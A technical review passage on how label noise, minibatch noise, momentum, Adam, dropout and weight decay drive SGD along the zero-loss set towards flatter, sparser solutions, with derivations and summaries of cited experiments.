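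The proof compares the noisy run with noiseless gradient descent on $L+\lambda R$. Over a limited stretch, the noisy parameters equal the noiseless ones plus mean-zero jitter and an error of at most one eighth of the distance the noiseless run can cover in that stretch. The proof then starts a new comparison from where the last one ended. Each stretch lowers $L+\lambda R$ by at least a fixed amount. Since $L+\lambda R$ can fall by only order $\lambda$ in total, the parameters reach an approximate stationary point after a limited number of stretches.

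Damian and colleagues extend the result to binary classification. Flipping each label at random with probability $p$ gives the expected cross-entropy a minimum at a finite output, $\log\frac{1-p}{p}$ in favour of the original label, or about 1.39 when $p=0.2$. The noise covariance at the minimum is again proportional to the Hessian, and the same theorem holds with $R$ multiplied by a constant that depends on the loss. Extending Zhang and colleagues' separate theory of two-layer linear networks to classification is still an open problem.

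### Separating the slow movement from the fast

Li and colleagues avoided the chain of comparisons by tracking a quantity that barely changes during the fast movement across the valley. For any point $\theta$ near the zero-loss set, this quantity is $\Phi(\theta)$, the point on the set where *gradient flow* starting from $\theta$ ends. Gradient flow is noiseless gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

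In the two-parameter example, a gradient descent step changes the imbalance $u^2-v^2$ only at second order in the step size, so gradient flow keeps it constant. $\Phi$ therefore maps $(u,v)$ to the perfect fit with the same imbalance. A noisy step perpendicular to the set of perfect fits changes $uv$ to first order but the imbalance only to second order. Tracking $\Phi$ thus means tracking the imbalance and ignoring the fluctuations in $uv$.

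The next step is to speed up time by a factor of $\eta^{-2}$, so that one unit of time $t$ contains $\eta^{-2}$ training steps. In a continuous approximation, the parameters $X$ then obey the stochastic differential equation

$$dX=-\frac1\eta\nabla L(X)\,dt+\Sigma(X)^{1/2}\,dW,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the noise covariance and $W$ is Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk. The gradient term grows without limit as $\eta$ goes to zero. But $\Phi$ does not change along gradient flow, so this term drops out of the equation for $\Phi(X)$ exactly. The chain rule for random processes, Itô's lemma, leaves

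$$d\Phi(X)=\partial\Phi\,\Sigma^{1/2}\,dW+\tfrac12\,\partial^2\Phi[\Sigma]\,dt .$$

The square bracket means a sum of second derivatives weighted by the entries of $\Sigma$. No power of $\eta$ remains in the equation. In the limit as $\eta$ goes to zero, $X$ lies on the zero-loss set and equals $\Phi(X)$, so the equation alone describes the movement along the set.

Gary Katzenberger proved a general theorem of this kind in 1991 for random processes that a strong force holds on a surface. Li and colleagues showed that the theorem applies to SGD, which moves in discrete steps, and expressed the derivatives of $\Phi$ in terms of the derivatives of the loss.

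### The four terms of the limiting equation

Let $H$ be the Hessian at a perfect fit and $P$ the projection onto the directions along the zero-loss set. Split the noise covariance into a part along the set, $\Sigma_\parallel=P\Sigma P$, a part across it, $\Sigma_\perp=(I-P)\Sigma(I-P)$, and a mixed part, $\Sigma_{\perp,\parallel}=(I-P)\Sigma P$. Write $G[M]=\sum_{j,k}M_{jk}\,\partial_j\partial_k\nabla L$ for the second derivatives of the gradient, weighted by a matrix $M$, and $H^\dagger$ for the matrix that inverts $H$ in the steep directions and is zero in the flat ones. The position $Y$ on the zero-loss set then follows

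$$dY=\Sigma_\parallel^{1/2}dW-\tfrac12H^\dagger G[\Sigma_\parallel]\,dt-P\,G[H^\dagger\Sigma_{\perp,\parallel}]\,dt-\tfrac12P\,G[V]\,dt,$$

where the matrix $V$ solves $HV+VH=\Sigma_\perp$.

| Term | Effect |
|---|---|
| $\Sigma_\parallel^{1/2}dW$ | Random wandering along the set |
| $-\tfrac12H^\dagger G[\Sigma_\parallel]\,dt$ | A correction that keeps the wandering on the set where the set curves |
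| $-P\,G[H^\dagger\Sigma_{\perp,\parallel}]\,dt$ | A push caused by correlation between kicks along the set and kicks across it |
| $-\tfrac12P\,G[V]\,dt$ | The push caused by the jitter across the valley, whose covariance is $\eta V$ |

With label noise and one example per step, $\Sigma=\sigma^2H$ at every perfect fit. The Hessian is zero along the set, so $\Sigma_\parallel$ and $\Sigma_{\perp,\parallel}$ are both zero. The wandering, its correction and the mixed push all vanish, and with them the only random part of the equation. For the remaining push, $V=\tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}(I-P)$ solves the equation for $V$, since $H(I-P)=H$. This is the uniform jitter from the simple valley. The loss is constant along the set, so $G[P]$ has no component in that direction, and replacing $I-P$ by $I$ does not change the push. Finally, $G[I]$ is the gradient of the trace of the Hessian, which leaves

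$$\frac{dY}{dt}=-\frac{\sigma^2}{4}\,\nabla_T\operatorname{tr}H(Y).$$

This is the limiting flow for label noise, and it is gradient flow on $\tfrac{\sigma^2}{4}$ times the sharpness. The paper's informal introduction has $\tfrac12$ in place of $\tfrac14$, but the formal corollary has the correct factor. In the two-parameter example, the flow shrinks the imbalance as $e^{-\sigma^2t}$, which matches the small-step rate found earlier.

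*Isotropic* noise, which has the same strength in every direction, behaves differently. If $\Sigma=I$, the wandering along the set stays, and so does its correction. Solving for the jitter gives $V=\tfrac12H^\dagger$ because a steep direction no longer receives stronger kicks to offset its stronger pull. The push becomes

$$-\tfrac14\nabla_T\log|H|_+,$$

where the *pseudo-determinant* $|H|_+$ is the product of the nonzero eigenvalues. (The corollary for isotropic noise in the paper has $\tfrac12$ here, but the general equation gives $\tfrac14$.) The logarithm responds to proportional changes. Halving an eigenvalue of 0.02 counts as much as halving one of 100, whereas the trace barely registers the smaller change.

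The wandering also means that isotropic noise favours flat regions only on average. In the two-parameter example, the push is too weak to hold the parameters near the balanced point. The long-run density it would produce falls off as one over the distance along the hyperbola, too slowly to have a finite integral, so the position never settles into a stable distribution. Real SGD noise is also far from isotropic, and *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), a review, calls extreme anisotropy a defining feature of it. For noise that is neither isotropic nor proportional to the Hessian, the push need not point downhill on any fixed function.

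### Momentum changes the speed

Practitioners usually add *momentum* to SGD, which means that each step repeats a fraction $\beta$ of the previous one:

$$\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k-\eta\,g_k+\beta(\theta_k-\theta_{k-1}),$$

where $g_k$ is the noisy gradient. Under a steady gradient, the parameters then move $1/(1-\beta)$ times as fast. Damian and colleagues find that momentum also multiplies the regularisation strength $\lambda$ by $1/(1-\beta)$. At small learning rates the regulariser is still a quarter of the trace. With the common choice $\beta=0.9$, both factors are 10, and the drift is about 100 times faster per step.

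In *The Marginal Value of Momentum for Small Learning Rate SGD*, Wang, Malladi and colleagues (2023) proved that SGD with learning rate $\eta$ and momentum $\beta$ has the same limiting equation along the zero-loss set as plain SGD with learning rate $\eta/(1-\beta)$, for general gradient noise. At small learning rates, adding momentum, like raising the learning rate, therefore changes how fast the network moves along the set but not where it goes. When they fine-tuned a language model on five tasks, the average accuracy with and without momentum differed by at most 0.7 percentage points. Momentum did help when they trained an image classifier with large batches, where the best learning rate is large and the small-learning-rate approximation is poor.

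Momentum can speed up the drift only up to a limit. Cowsik, Can and Glorioso (2022), in *Flatter, Faster*, calculated that the drift takes a time proportional to $(1-\beta)^2/\eta^2$ at a given noise strength. But each random kick from the noise affects the momentum for about $1/(1-\beta)$ steps, and if this is longer than the drift time, it disrupts the drift. The two times match when $1-\beta$ is proportional to $\eta^{2/3}$, and the drift then takes of order $\eta^{-2/3}$ steps instead of $\eta^{-2}$. The theorem of Wang and colleagues does not cover this much momentum, because in these terms it requires $(1-\beta)^2$ to be much larger than $\eta$. Cowsik and colleagues still obtain a flow down a quarter of the trace, because they let the noise strength go to zero before the learning rate.

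They tested the prediction on ResNet-18, an image classifier, using CIFAR-10. They first trained it without noise until it classified every training image correctly, then continued with label noise at various values of $\eta$ and $\beta$. The value of $1-\beta$ that gave the best test accuracy grew as $\eta^{0.66}$, very close to the predicted $\eta^{2/3}$. This is indirect evidence, because they chose the best $\beta$ by test accuracy, not by drift speed.

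### Adam changes the regulariser

Adam keeps a running average $v_j$ of the squared gradient for each parameter $j$ and divides the step in that parameter by $\sqrt{v_j}$. At a perfect fit with label noise, the average squared gradient is $\sigma^2H_{jj}$, where $H_{jj}$ is the corresponding diagonal entry of the Hessian. The division weakens the jitter in parameters with large $H_{jj}$, so the push weights the slope of each $H_{jj}$ by $1/\sqrt{H_{jj}}$. The weighted slope is twice the slope of $\sqrt{H_{jj}}$. According to *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness*, the drift can therefore stop only at points where

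$$\operatorname{tr}\big(\operatorname{Diag}(H)^{1/2}\big)=\sum_j\sqrt{H_{jj}}$$

has no slope along the zero-loss set.

In practice Adam divides by $\sqrt{v_j}+\epsilon_0$, with a small constant $\epsilon_0$ that prevents division by zero. This changes the regulariser to

$$\sum_j\left[\sqrt{H_{jj}}-\frac{\epsilon_0}{\sigma}\log\Big(1+\frac{\sigma}{\epsilon_0}\sqrt{H_{jj}}\Big)\right].$$

When $\epsilon_0$ is much larger than the typical gradient noise, the sum is close to $\frac{\sigma}{2\epsilon_0}\operatorname{tr}H$, and Adam reduces the same sharpness as SGD.

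In the four-parameter model $f=ab\,x_1+cd\,x_2$ with the single training input $(1,1)$, SGD reduces the sharpness, $a^2+b^2+c^2+d^2$, while Adam reduces $|a|+|b|+|c|+|d|$. Suppose both units are balanced, with weight $w$ on the coin and $1-w$ on the end of the level. The sharpness is then 2 for every $w$, so SGD cannot reduce it further by changing the mixture. Adam's regulariser is $2(\sqrt w+\sqrt{1-w})$, which is 2.83 for an even split and 2 when all the weight is on one input. If its running averages keep up with the drift, Adam should therefore keep shifting weight to whichever input already has more, until the network follows only that input.

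*Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* includes two experiments, one in which Adam's implicit bias helps and one in which it hurts. The first is a linear regression with 10,000 unknown coefficients, of which only 50 are nonzero, fitted with a diagonal linear network. Adam's test loss dropped sharply towards zero at about 420 training examples, while SGD's fell more gradually as the number of examples grew. Dividing by $v_j^q$ instead of $\sqrt{v_j}$ changes the regulariser to $\sum_jH_{jj}^{1-q}$, and even small positive values of $q$ produced the same sudden drop, which suggests that the gain comes from the division. In the second experiment, linear networks with two and five layers were trained to recover a low-rank matrix. Adam reached a lower value of its own regulariser than SGD, but a higher trace and a higher test error.

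In the regression, the Hessian is diagonal on average, so its diagonal entries are its eigenvalues. In general, the sum of the square roots of the diagonal entries, unlike the trace, depends on the choice of coordinates.

The theorem for Adam assumes that $1-\beta_2$ shrinks in proportion to $\eta^2$, where $\beta_2$ is the fraction of the running average that Adam keeps at each step. The average then changes on the same time scale as the drift. The theorem does not cover weight decay, which shrinks all parameters slightly at every step and is standard in AdamW, a popular variant of Adam.

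### Where the theorems stop

Li and colleagues prove that the distribution of SGD's position at any fixed time $t$ converges to that of the limiting equation as $\eta$ goes to zero, but they don't show how small $\eta$ must be for a good approximation. The theorem for Adam gives an error of order $\eta^{1/4}$, up to logarithms, which is 0.18 at $\eta=0.001$ before any constants. The result of Damian and colleagues allows larger learning rates, but only below $2/\ell$. Hofmann points out that modern networks routinely train at or beyond the stability limit $2/h_{\max}$. Just beyond this limit in the two-parameter model, the residual keeps oscillating even without noise, and the oscillation shrinks the imbalance. Movement towards flatter solutions in a real network is therefore not always a sign of noise-driven drift.

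The limiting equation also requires a smooth zero-loss set on which the Hessian has constant rank, meaning the same number of nonzero eigenvalues everywhere. The drift can lead toward a place where this condition fails. In the four-parameter model with the additional training input $(0,1)$ and label 0, the rank drops from two to one at the crossing $c=d=0$, where the sharpness is also lowest. On either of the surfaces that cross there, the limiting flow shrinks whichever of $c$ and $d$ is nonzero as $e^{-\sigma^2t/2}$, so it approaches the crossing but does not reach it in finite time. The theorem holds at every fixed time but does not describe what SGD does once it is so close that the jitter reaches across the crossing. The Kurdyka-Łojasiewicz condition of Damian and colleagues still holds there, with $\delta=\tfrac13$, but their bound on the number of steps gets worse as $\delta$ decreases.

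Neither general theorem guarantees that training finds the flattest perfect fit. Suppose that the only training example in the four-parameter model is the input $(1,2)$ with label 1, so that a perfect fit requires $ab+2cd=1$. The sharpness is then $a^2+b^2+4c^2+4d^2$. Its minimum is 2, at $a=b=1$, $c=d=0$, where the network uses only the first input. But the point $a=b=0$, $c=d=\sqrt{1/2}$, where the network uses only the second, is a saddle point with sharpness 4. A small disturbance of $a$ and $b$ in the same direction lets the drift move away from it. If $a$ and $b$ start at exactly zero, however, they stay at zero, because both of their gradients are zero whatever the label noise. Damian and colleagues note that their theorem permits training to approach such a saddle and later leave it. Li and colleagues proved that the limiting flow reaches the best solution for sparse regression with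 a diagonal linear network, but they needed a separate argument specific to that model.

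## Does ordinary minibatch noise keep moving a network that already fits its data?

Minibatch noise does not move a network that fits its data exactly. The loss on a single example is never negative, so a perfect fit minimises the loss on each of the $n$ examples, and each example's gradient is zero. Every minibatch step is therefore zero, and the parameters stay fixed. Wojtowytsch (2021), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Noise of Machine Learning Type*, states as a lemma that the noise covariance is zero everywhere on the zero-loss set. Damian and colleagues point out that minibatch SGD, unlike SGD with label noise, therefore stays stuck if it starts at a poor solution that fits the data perfectly.

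Ziyin, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Strength of Minibatch Noise in SGD*, use the same fact against a common approximation, which takes the covariance of minibatch noise to be proportional to the Hessian. With label noise this is exactly right at a perfect fit. With minibatch noise alone it can't be, because the covariance there is zero while the Hessian still has positive eigenvalues. Close to a perfect fit, with squared loss and one example per step, the covariance is approximately

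$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n r_i^2\,\nabla f_\theta(x_i)\nabla f_\theta(x_i)^\top,\qquad r_i=f_\theta(x_i)-y_i .$$

Label noise replaces $r_i^2$ with the constant $\sigma^2$. Minibatch noise therefore resembles label noise whose variance is the current squared training error, and it fades as the fit improves.

A real network only comes close to a perfect fit, so how quickly the noise fades also matters. Wojtowytsch proves a convergence theorem that applies when the noise variance is at most a fixed multiple of the loss and the squared gradient is at least a fixed multiple of the loss. The second condition holds near the zero-loss set if the output gradients are bounded and stay well away from linear dependence. At a small but fixed learning rate, the expected loss then falls by at least a constant factor at every step, and the parameters converge to a single perfect fit. With noise of constant strength,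 the usual guarantee is only that the loss falls to a level proportional to the learning rate, where the jitter continues indefinitely.

### How fast different kinds of noise act

Shalova, Schlichting and Peletier (2024), in *Singular-limit analysis of gradient descent with noise injection*, compare minibatch noise with other kinds in one framework. They write the noisy loss as $\hat L(\theta,z)$, where the random variables $z$ have mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, and $\hat L(\theta,0)$ is the ordinary loss. For small noise, averaging over $z$ gives

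$$L(\theta)+\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\Delta_z\hat L(\theta,0),$$

where $\Delta_z$ is the sum of the second derivatives in the noise variables. If the second term has a slope along the zero-loss set, each step moves the parameters down that slope by an amount of order $\eta\sigma^2$. Covering a fixed distance then takes about $1/(\eta\sigma^2)$ steps.

*Dropout* works in this way. At each step it switches off every hidden unit with probability $p$ and multiplies the outputs of the remaining units by $1/(1-p)$, which keeps each unit's average output the same. Here $\sigma^2=p/(1-p)$. Label noise is slower because it enters the squared loss as $(f_\theta(x_i)-y_i-z_i)^2$, whose second derivative in $z_i$ is the same for all parameters, so the noise adds only a constant to the average loss. The drift then comes only from the jitter across the valley, which takes about $1/(\eta^2\sigma^2)$ steps.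 At $\eta=0.01$ and $\sigma^2=0.1$, the time scale is 1,000 steps for dropout and 100,000 for label noise.

Shalova and colleagues prove that, under minibatch noise, the parameters stay where they first reach the zero-loss set on both time scales. Minibatch noise multiplies the loss on each example by a random factor $1+z_i$, so the second derivative of the loss with respect to the noise is zero and there is no movement on the faster time scale. Drift on the slower one requires random updates at the zero-loss set, but every example's gradient is zero there. The version of SGD that Shalova and colleagues study includes each example in the batch independently, so the batch size varies, but the gradients at a perfect fit are also zero for batches of fixed size.

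| Noise | Steps to move a fixed distance | What the noise reduces along the zero-loss set |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout in a two-layer network | $1/(\eta\sigma^2)$ | The squared contributions of the hidden units to the output |
| Random shifts of all parameters before each gradient | $1/(\eta\sigma^2)$ | Sharpness |
| Label noise | $1/(\eta^2\sigma^2)$ | Sharpness |
| Isotropic noise added to the gradient | $1/(\eta^2\sigma^2)$ | Log pseudo-determinant of the Hessian, on average, with random wandering |
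| Minibatch noise | No movement on either time scale | Nothing |

Variational training also shifts the parameters randomly, because it learns a distribution over them and samples from it at each step. *Characterizing the Edge of Stability in Variational Training Without Priors* (2026) makes the same comparison for a linear model and finds that the sampling noise persists at a perfect fit, where minibatch noise vanishes. Combining minibatch noise with dropout leaves the drift from dropout unchanged, and combining it with label noise changes only the drift's speed.

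Dropout is faster than label noise, and it can also lead to a different function. In the four-parameter model $f=ab\,x_1+cd\,x_2$, trained on the input $(1,1)$ with label 1, averaging the squared error over dropout gives exactly

$$(ab+cd-1)^2+\sigma^2\big((ab)^2+(cd)^2\big).$$

On the zero-loss set, the second term is smallest at $ab=cd=\tfrac12$, so dropout evens out the weights on the coin and the end of the level. When both weights started at 0.5, as before, label noise alone raised the weight on the coin to 0.72. Adding mild dropout would keep both weights near 0.5 if the learning rate were small enough.

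### What minibatch noise does on the way to a fit

Minibatch noise moves the network before the fit is exact. In the two-parameter model $f=uv\,x$, each step multiplies the imbalance $u^2-v^2$ by $1-\eta^2r^2$, where $r$ is the residual. Without label noise, $r$ goes to zero, so this factor approaches 1.

A single training example leaves no choice of batch, so take two, with inputs $\sqrt{0.5}$ and $\sqrt{1.5}$ and labels equal to the inputs. The perfect fits are still $uv=1$ and the full loss is still $\tfrac12(uv-1)^2$. A step on the first example is half as long as a full-batch step, and a step on the second is one and a half times as long. The imbalance after $k$ steps is therefore the starting imbalance times

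$$\prod_{j<k}\big(1-\eta^2s_j^2(u_jv_j-1)^2\big),\qquad s_j=0.5\ \text{or}\ 1.5 .$$

When training starts at $u=3$, $v=0$ with $\eta=0.05$, the mean squared error of $uv$ shrinks by about 65% per step. The squared errors therefore have a finite sum, and the imbalance converges to a number above zero, falling by about 0.5% in total, from 9 to 8.96. Full-batch gradient descent would remove about 0.4%, so the random choice of examples accounts for only 0.1 percentage points. Label noise with $\sigma=0.5$ would halve the imbalance in roughly a thousand steps and keep reducing it.

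At small learning rates, fitting the data takes about $1/\eta$ steps, and each step reduces the imbalance by a fraction of order $\eta^2$. The total reduction is therefore of order $\eta$, which vanishes in the limit that Shalova and colleagues study. At the learning rates people use in practice, the reduction may be substantial, especially if the loss falls slowly.

Pesme, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2021), in *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks*, calculated the total effect for a linear model whose coefficient on input $j$ is $\beta_j=p_j^2-q_j^2$. With $u=p_j+q_j$ and $v=p_j-q_j$, this coefficient is the product $uv$ and the imbalance is $4p_jq_j$. Both $p_j$ and $q_j$ start at $\alpha_j$, so $\beta_j$ starts at zero. A step on example $i$ multiplies $p_j$ by $1-\eta r_ix_{ij}$ and $q_j$ by $1+\eta r_ix_{ij}$, so it multiplies $p_jq_j$ by $1-\eta^2r_i^2x_{ij}^2$.

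Gradient flow keeps $p_jq_j$ at its starting value, $\alpha_j^2$. The starting scale then determines which perfect fit it reaches. As the scale grows, the selected solution approaches the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. As it shrinks, the selected solution approaches the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, which tends to be sparse. SGD reduces $p_jq_j$ along the way, so it ends where gradient flow would have ended from the smaller *effective initialisation*

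$$\alpha_{\infty,j}=\alpha_j\exp\!\Big(-2\eta\,\Big(\frac1n\sum_i x_{ij}^2\Big)\int_0^\infty L(t)\,dt\Big),\qquad L=\frac1{4n}\sum_i r_i^2 ,$$

where one training step takes time $\eta$. The noise acts through the integral of the training loss, so a run whose loss falls more slowly ends at a sparser solution. Pesme and colleagues prove this for a continuous approximation to SGD that treats all squared residuals as equal to their average. With high probability, if the learning rate is below an explicit limit, the process converges to a perfect fit and the formula holds.

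Let $M$ be the smallest sum of absolute coefficients among all perfect fits. For small $\alpha$, Pesme and colleagues show that the loss integral is of order $M\log(M/\alpha^2)$. This order doesn't depend on the learning rate $\eta$, so the exponent goes to zero with $\eta$, which agrees with Shalova and colleagues. But the largest learning rate that Pesme and colleagues' theorem allows is roughly proportional to $1/M$, which cancels the factor $M$ in the integral. Under an additional assumption that the coefficients stay bounded, they prove that $\alpha_\infty/\alpha$ is at most $(\alpha^2/M)^\zeta$ for some $\zeta>0$, so a small initial scale shrinks by at least a power of itself.

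Their experiments used 40 examples with 100 random inputs each, and labels that depended on only five of the inputs. SGD and full-batch gradient descent used the same learning rate, the largest at which they converged. SGD's solution had a lower validation error than gradient descent's at every starting scale shown, sometimes by more than a factor of ten. Of two SGD runs starting from $\alpha=0.1$, the one with the larger loss integral ended with the lower validation error.

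They also tested the formula directly. After an SGD run from $\alpha=0.01$, they calculated $\alpha_\infty$ from the recorded losses and ran full-batch gradient descent from that initialisation, which reached nearly the same solution as SGD. In this model, at least, minibatch noise changes the final solution in almost the same way as a smaller initialisation does.

Adding label noise with standard deviation $2\delta$ replaces $L$ in the integral with $L+\delta^2$. If $\delta$ stays constant, the exponent keeps growing as long as training continues, and the initial scale matters less and less.

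Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, found a weaker effect in linear networks with fully connected layers. Such a network learns the components of its target one after another, starting with the largest. The noise along each component peaks before the network has fully learned it and then decays to zero. (Similarly, in the two-parameter model, the random part of the change in a balanced unit's $uv$ is proportional to $uv(1-uv)$, which is largest when the unit is half trained.) Without label noise, SGD and gradient flow end at the same point along each component and differ mainly in how long each component takes to learn. However, their derivation assumes balanced layers, which leaves no imbalance for the noise to remove. Their experiments without this assumption agreed qualitatively, so the benefit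 that Pesme and colleagues proved may depend on the diagonal architecture.

### Large steps that hold the loss above zero

If the learning rate is large enough, SGD may never settle into a perfect fit, even when one exists. In *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features*, Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues (2023) studied training runs in which the loss soon stops falling and stays near some positive level until the learning rate is lowered. They call this *loss stabilisation*. The parameters jump back and forth between the walls of a valley, and the minibatch noise persists because the residuals never disappear.

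Minibatch noise can provably persist in a model with one parameter, $f=\theta^2x$, whose training data the value $\theta=1$ fits exactly. For example, if all inputs lie between 1 and 1.1, the noise persists at any learning rate between 1 and about 1.03. From any start between 0 and 1, the loss stays between two positive levels forever, and $\theta$ eventually alternates between values below and above 1. However, this model has no surface of perfect fits along which to drift.

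Andriushchenko and colleagues connect loss stabilisation with drift by rewriting SGD as full-batch gradient descent with altered labels. Suppose SGD picks example $i$. They set the labels of all other examples to the network's current outputs, which removes those examples' gradients, and move the label of example $i$ away from the output so that its residual is $n times$ larger. The full-batch step is then identical to the SGD step. These label changes average to zero over the choice of $i$, and their variance is proportional to the loss. If the loss stays constant, so does the overall strength of this label noise.

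They therefore conjecture that SGD during loss stabilisation behaves like gradient descent with constant label noise. In their experiment with a diagonal linear network, the loss settled near $10^{-1.5}$. With one example per step, this corresponds to $\sigma\approx0.25$, half the label noise in the two-parameter example. The label-noise theorems don't prove the conjecture, because they assume independent label errors and parameters close to the zero-loss set. Here the errors come from the network's residuals, and the loss may be far from zero.

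For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the test error ranged from 12% to 35%, depending on the learning rate and when it was lowered. Training longer at a large learning rate lowered the test error, even though the training loss did not decrease during that phase. These runs used weight decay but no momentum or data augmentation.

In separate experiments without weight decay, Andriushchenko and colleagues trained DenseNet-100, another image classifier. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, its test error was 60% with small steps and 35% with large ones. They also measured the sparsity of the features as the fraction of units in a layer with a nonzero output, averaged over the training images. Units whose outputs had a correlation of at least 0.95 counted as one. In the last block of the network, the fraction was typically 50–60% after training with small steps and 10–20% with larger ones,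 and it fell gradually during loss stabilisation.

It is hard to say how much of this comes from the noise. In similar experiments with ResNets, the early and middle layers stayed very close to their random starting values when the steps were small, so part of the difference may come from how much those layers learned while fitting the data. In the diagonal linear network, full-batch gradient descent with large steps generally failed to find the sparsest solution, so large steps alone were not enough. Andriushchenko and colleagues also leave open whether sparser features cause the lower test error on natural images.

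Wojtowytsch (2021), in the second part of *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Noise of Machine Learning Type*, found a similar divide in a continuous-time model whose noise variance is proportional to the loss. Below a threshold learning rate, any stationary distribution lies entirely on the zero-loss set, and where training ends probably depends on where it starts. Above the threshold, there is a stationary distribution spread over the surrounding space, which concentrates near flat minima when the learning rate is only just above the threshold. The model's noise is isotropic, unlike that of real SGD, and there is no proof that training converges to the spread-out distribution.

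### What else keeps the noise alive

Minibatch noise can also persist for reasons other than a large learning rate. A network that sees each example only once may never fit its data exactly, and several common features of training can sustain the noise even over many passes through the data.

*Contradictory labels*, where the same input appears with different labels, keep the noise from vanishing. Wrong labels alone are not enough, since a sufficiently large network can usually fit them, and the noise then vanishes. The theorem of Blanc and colleagues applies if every input appears twice and its two labels always differ by the same amount. If that difference varies between inputs, the noise covariance weights each input differently and is generally no longer proportional to the Hessian. The general limiting equation of Li and colleagues can still apply if the best fits form a smooth surface,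 but the drift need not reduce the sharpness.

*Data augmentation* changes the training inputs randomly, for instance by cropping or flipping images. The noise still disappears if the network can fit every altered version. Otherwise some residuals remain. Ziyin and colleagues calculated that random errors in the inputs of a linear regression cause noise of the same form as random labels do, with a more complicated expression in place of $\sigma^2$. For small, smooth changes to the inputs, the framework of Shalova and colleagues gives a drift as fast as that of dropout, towards functions whose outputs are less sensitive to the inputs. This result does not cover crops and flips, which are large, abrupt changes.

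The theorems of Shalova and colleagues cover dropout in networks with smooth activations, in the limit where both the learning rate and the noise level $\sigma$ go to zero. For networks with several hidden layers, they prove the result only for Gaussian dropout, which multiplies each unit's output by a random number near 1 instead of switching units off. Ordinary dropout with $p=0.5$ has $\sigma^2=1$, which is far from the small-noise limit.

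Cross-entropy loss never reaches zero, so in general its minibatch noise fades without vanishing. If a two-class classifier favours the correct class by an output of 5, the loss and the size of its slope with respect to the output are both about 0.007. Treating this slope as label noise with $\sigma=0.007$ gives a drift more than 5,000 times slower than with $\sigma=0.5$. Large steps do not necessarily prevent the fading. According to *Convergence of Large-Stepsize SGD for the Cross-entropy Loss via Stochastic Lyapunov Stability* (2026), both the curvature and the noise shrink as the loss becomes small, so SGD returns to the stable region after each excursion and leaves it less and less often. The theorems about zero-loss sets don't apply directly to cross-entropy, which is why Damian and colleagues needed random label flips to create a finite minimum.

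*Weight decay* with coefficient $\lambda$ generally pulls the parameters slightly away from a perfect fit. Ziyin and colleagues show that this pull is enough to sustain minibatch noise in linear regression, even with error-free labels. Weight decay also moves the parameters along the zero-loss set when there is no noise. In the two-parameter example, it multiplies the imbalance by about $1-2\eta\lambda$ per step, so with $\eta=0.05$ and $\lambda=0.0005$ the imbalance halves in about 14,000 steps. A fall in sharpness during training with weight decay is therefore not by itself evidence that noise is driving the drift.

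With cross-entropy, weight decay also stops the outputs from growing indefinitely, which keeps the loss from approaching zero. D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, propose that weight decay and a large learning rate together sustain noise that acts like label noise. They conjecture that the network's average output settles at that of a stationary point of

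$$L(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2+\eta\,\sigma_{\eta,\lambda}^2\,\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\|\nabla f_\theta(x_i)\|^2 ,$$

where $\sigma_{\eta,\lambda}$ is the strength of the remaining noise. The last sum is the same quantity that label noise reduces.

The evidence is experimental. ResNet-18 networks trained with the same weight decay ended with the same training loss and parameter norm, but those that started with a large learning rate had a lower test error. The weight penalty therefore can't explain the difference. On Tiny ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs, the output gradients shrank steadily as $\eta\lambda$ increased, but the test error was lowest near $\eta\lambda=0.005$ and rose beyond it. For small $\eta\lambda$, the loss came close to zero and the noise died out.

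The conjecture is about an average over the noisy run. When D'Angelo and colleagues lowered the learning rate to let the network settle, the order of the gradient sizes across the initial learning rates reversed. They suggest that changing the learning rate and removing weight decay also changed the noise, and therefore which solution training favoured.

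## When does the drift lead to sparser or simpler functions?

Rescaling lets a network compute the same function at many different levels of sharpness. Among the functions that fit the data, the drift favours those that the network can compute at the lowest sharpness. If these are the simpler functions, minimising sharpness along the zero-loss set leads to a simple fit. For a diagonal linear network, a short calculation shows that a function's lowest achievable sharpness is a standard measure of its sparsity. Proofs for other models need much stronger assumptions.

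### From sharpness to a sum of absolute values

Li and colleagues studied a network with $2d$ parameters in which each weight is a difference of squares:

$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^d w_j x_j,\qquad w_j=u_j^2-v_j^2 .$$

The derivative of the output is $2u_jx_j$ in $u_j$ and $-2v_jx_j$ in $v_j$. At a perfect fit, the sharpness is the mean squared length of the output gradient, which gives

$$\operatorname{tr}H=4\sum_{j=1}^d h_j\,(u_j^2+v_j^2),\qquad h_j=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n x_{ij}^2 .$$

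For a given weight $w_j$, the sum $u_j^2+v_j^2$ equals $|w_j|$ plus twice the smaller of the two squares. It is lowest, at $|w_j|$, when the smaller one is zero. Minimising the sharpness over all perfect fits therefore means minimising

$$\sum_{j=1}^d h_j\,|w_j|$$

over all weight vectors that fit the data. This is a weighted $\ell_1$ norm, a sum of absolute values in which input $j$ counts in proportion to its mean square.

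A case with four inputs and three training examples shows why this favours sparse solutions. The examples are $(1,1,1,-1)$, $(1,1,-1,1)$ and $(1,-1,1,1)$, all with label 1. The weight vectors that fit them are $(1-t,\,t,\,t,\,t)$ for any $t$. All the $h_j$ are 1, so the norm is $|1-t|+3|t|$. It is smallest at $t=0$, where the network uses only the first input. The sum of squared weights is smallest at $t=\tfrac14$, where the network uses all four. On the new input $(1,-1,-1,-1)$, the sparse solution outputs 1 and the dense one outputs 0.

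Label noise leads to the sparse solution by shrinking the product $u_jv_j$ for every input. Minibatch noise also shrinks these products, but only until the training loss reaches zero. In the limiting flow for label noise, the product decays as $e^{-4\sigma^2h_jt}$, and at least one of $u_j$ and $v_j$ converges to zero.

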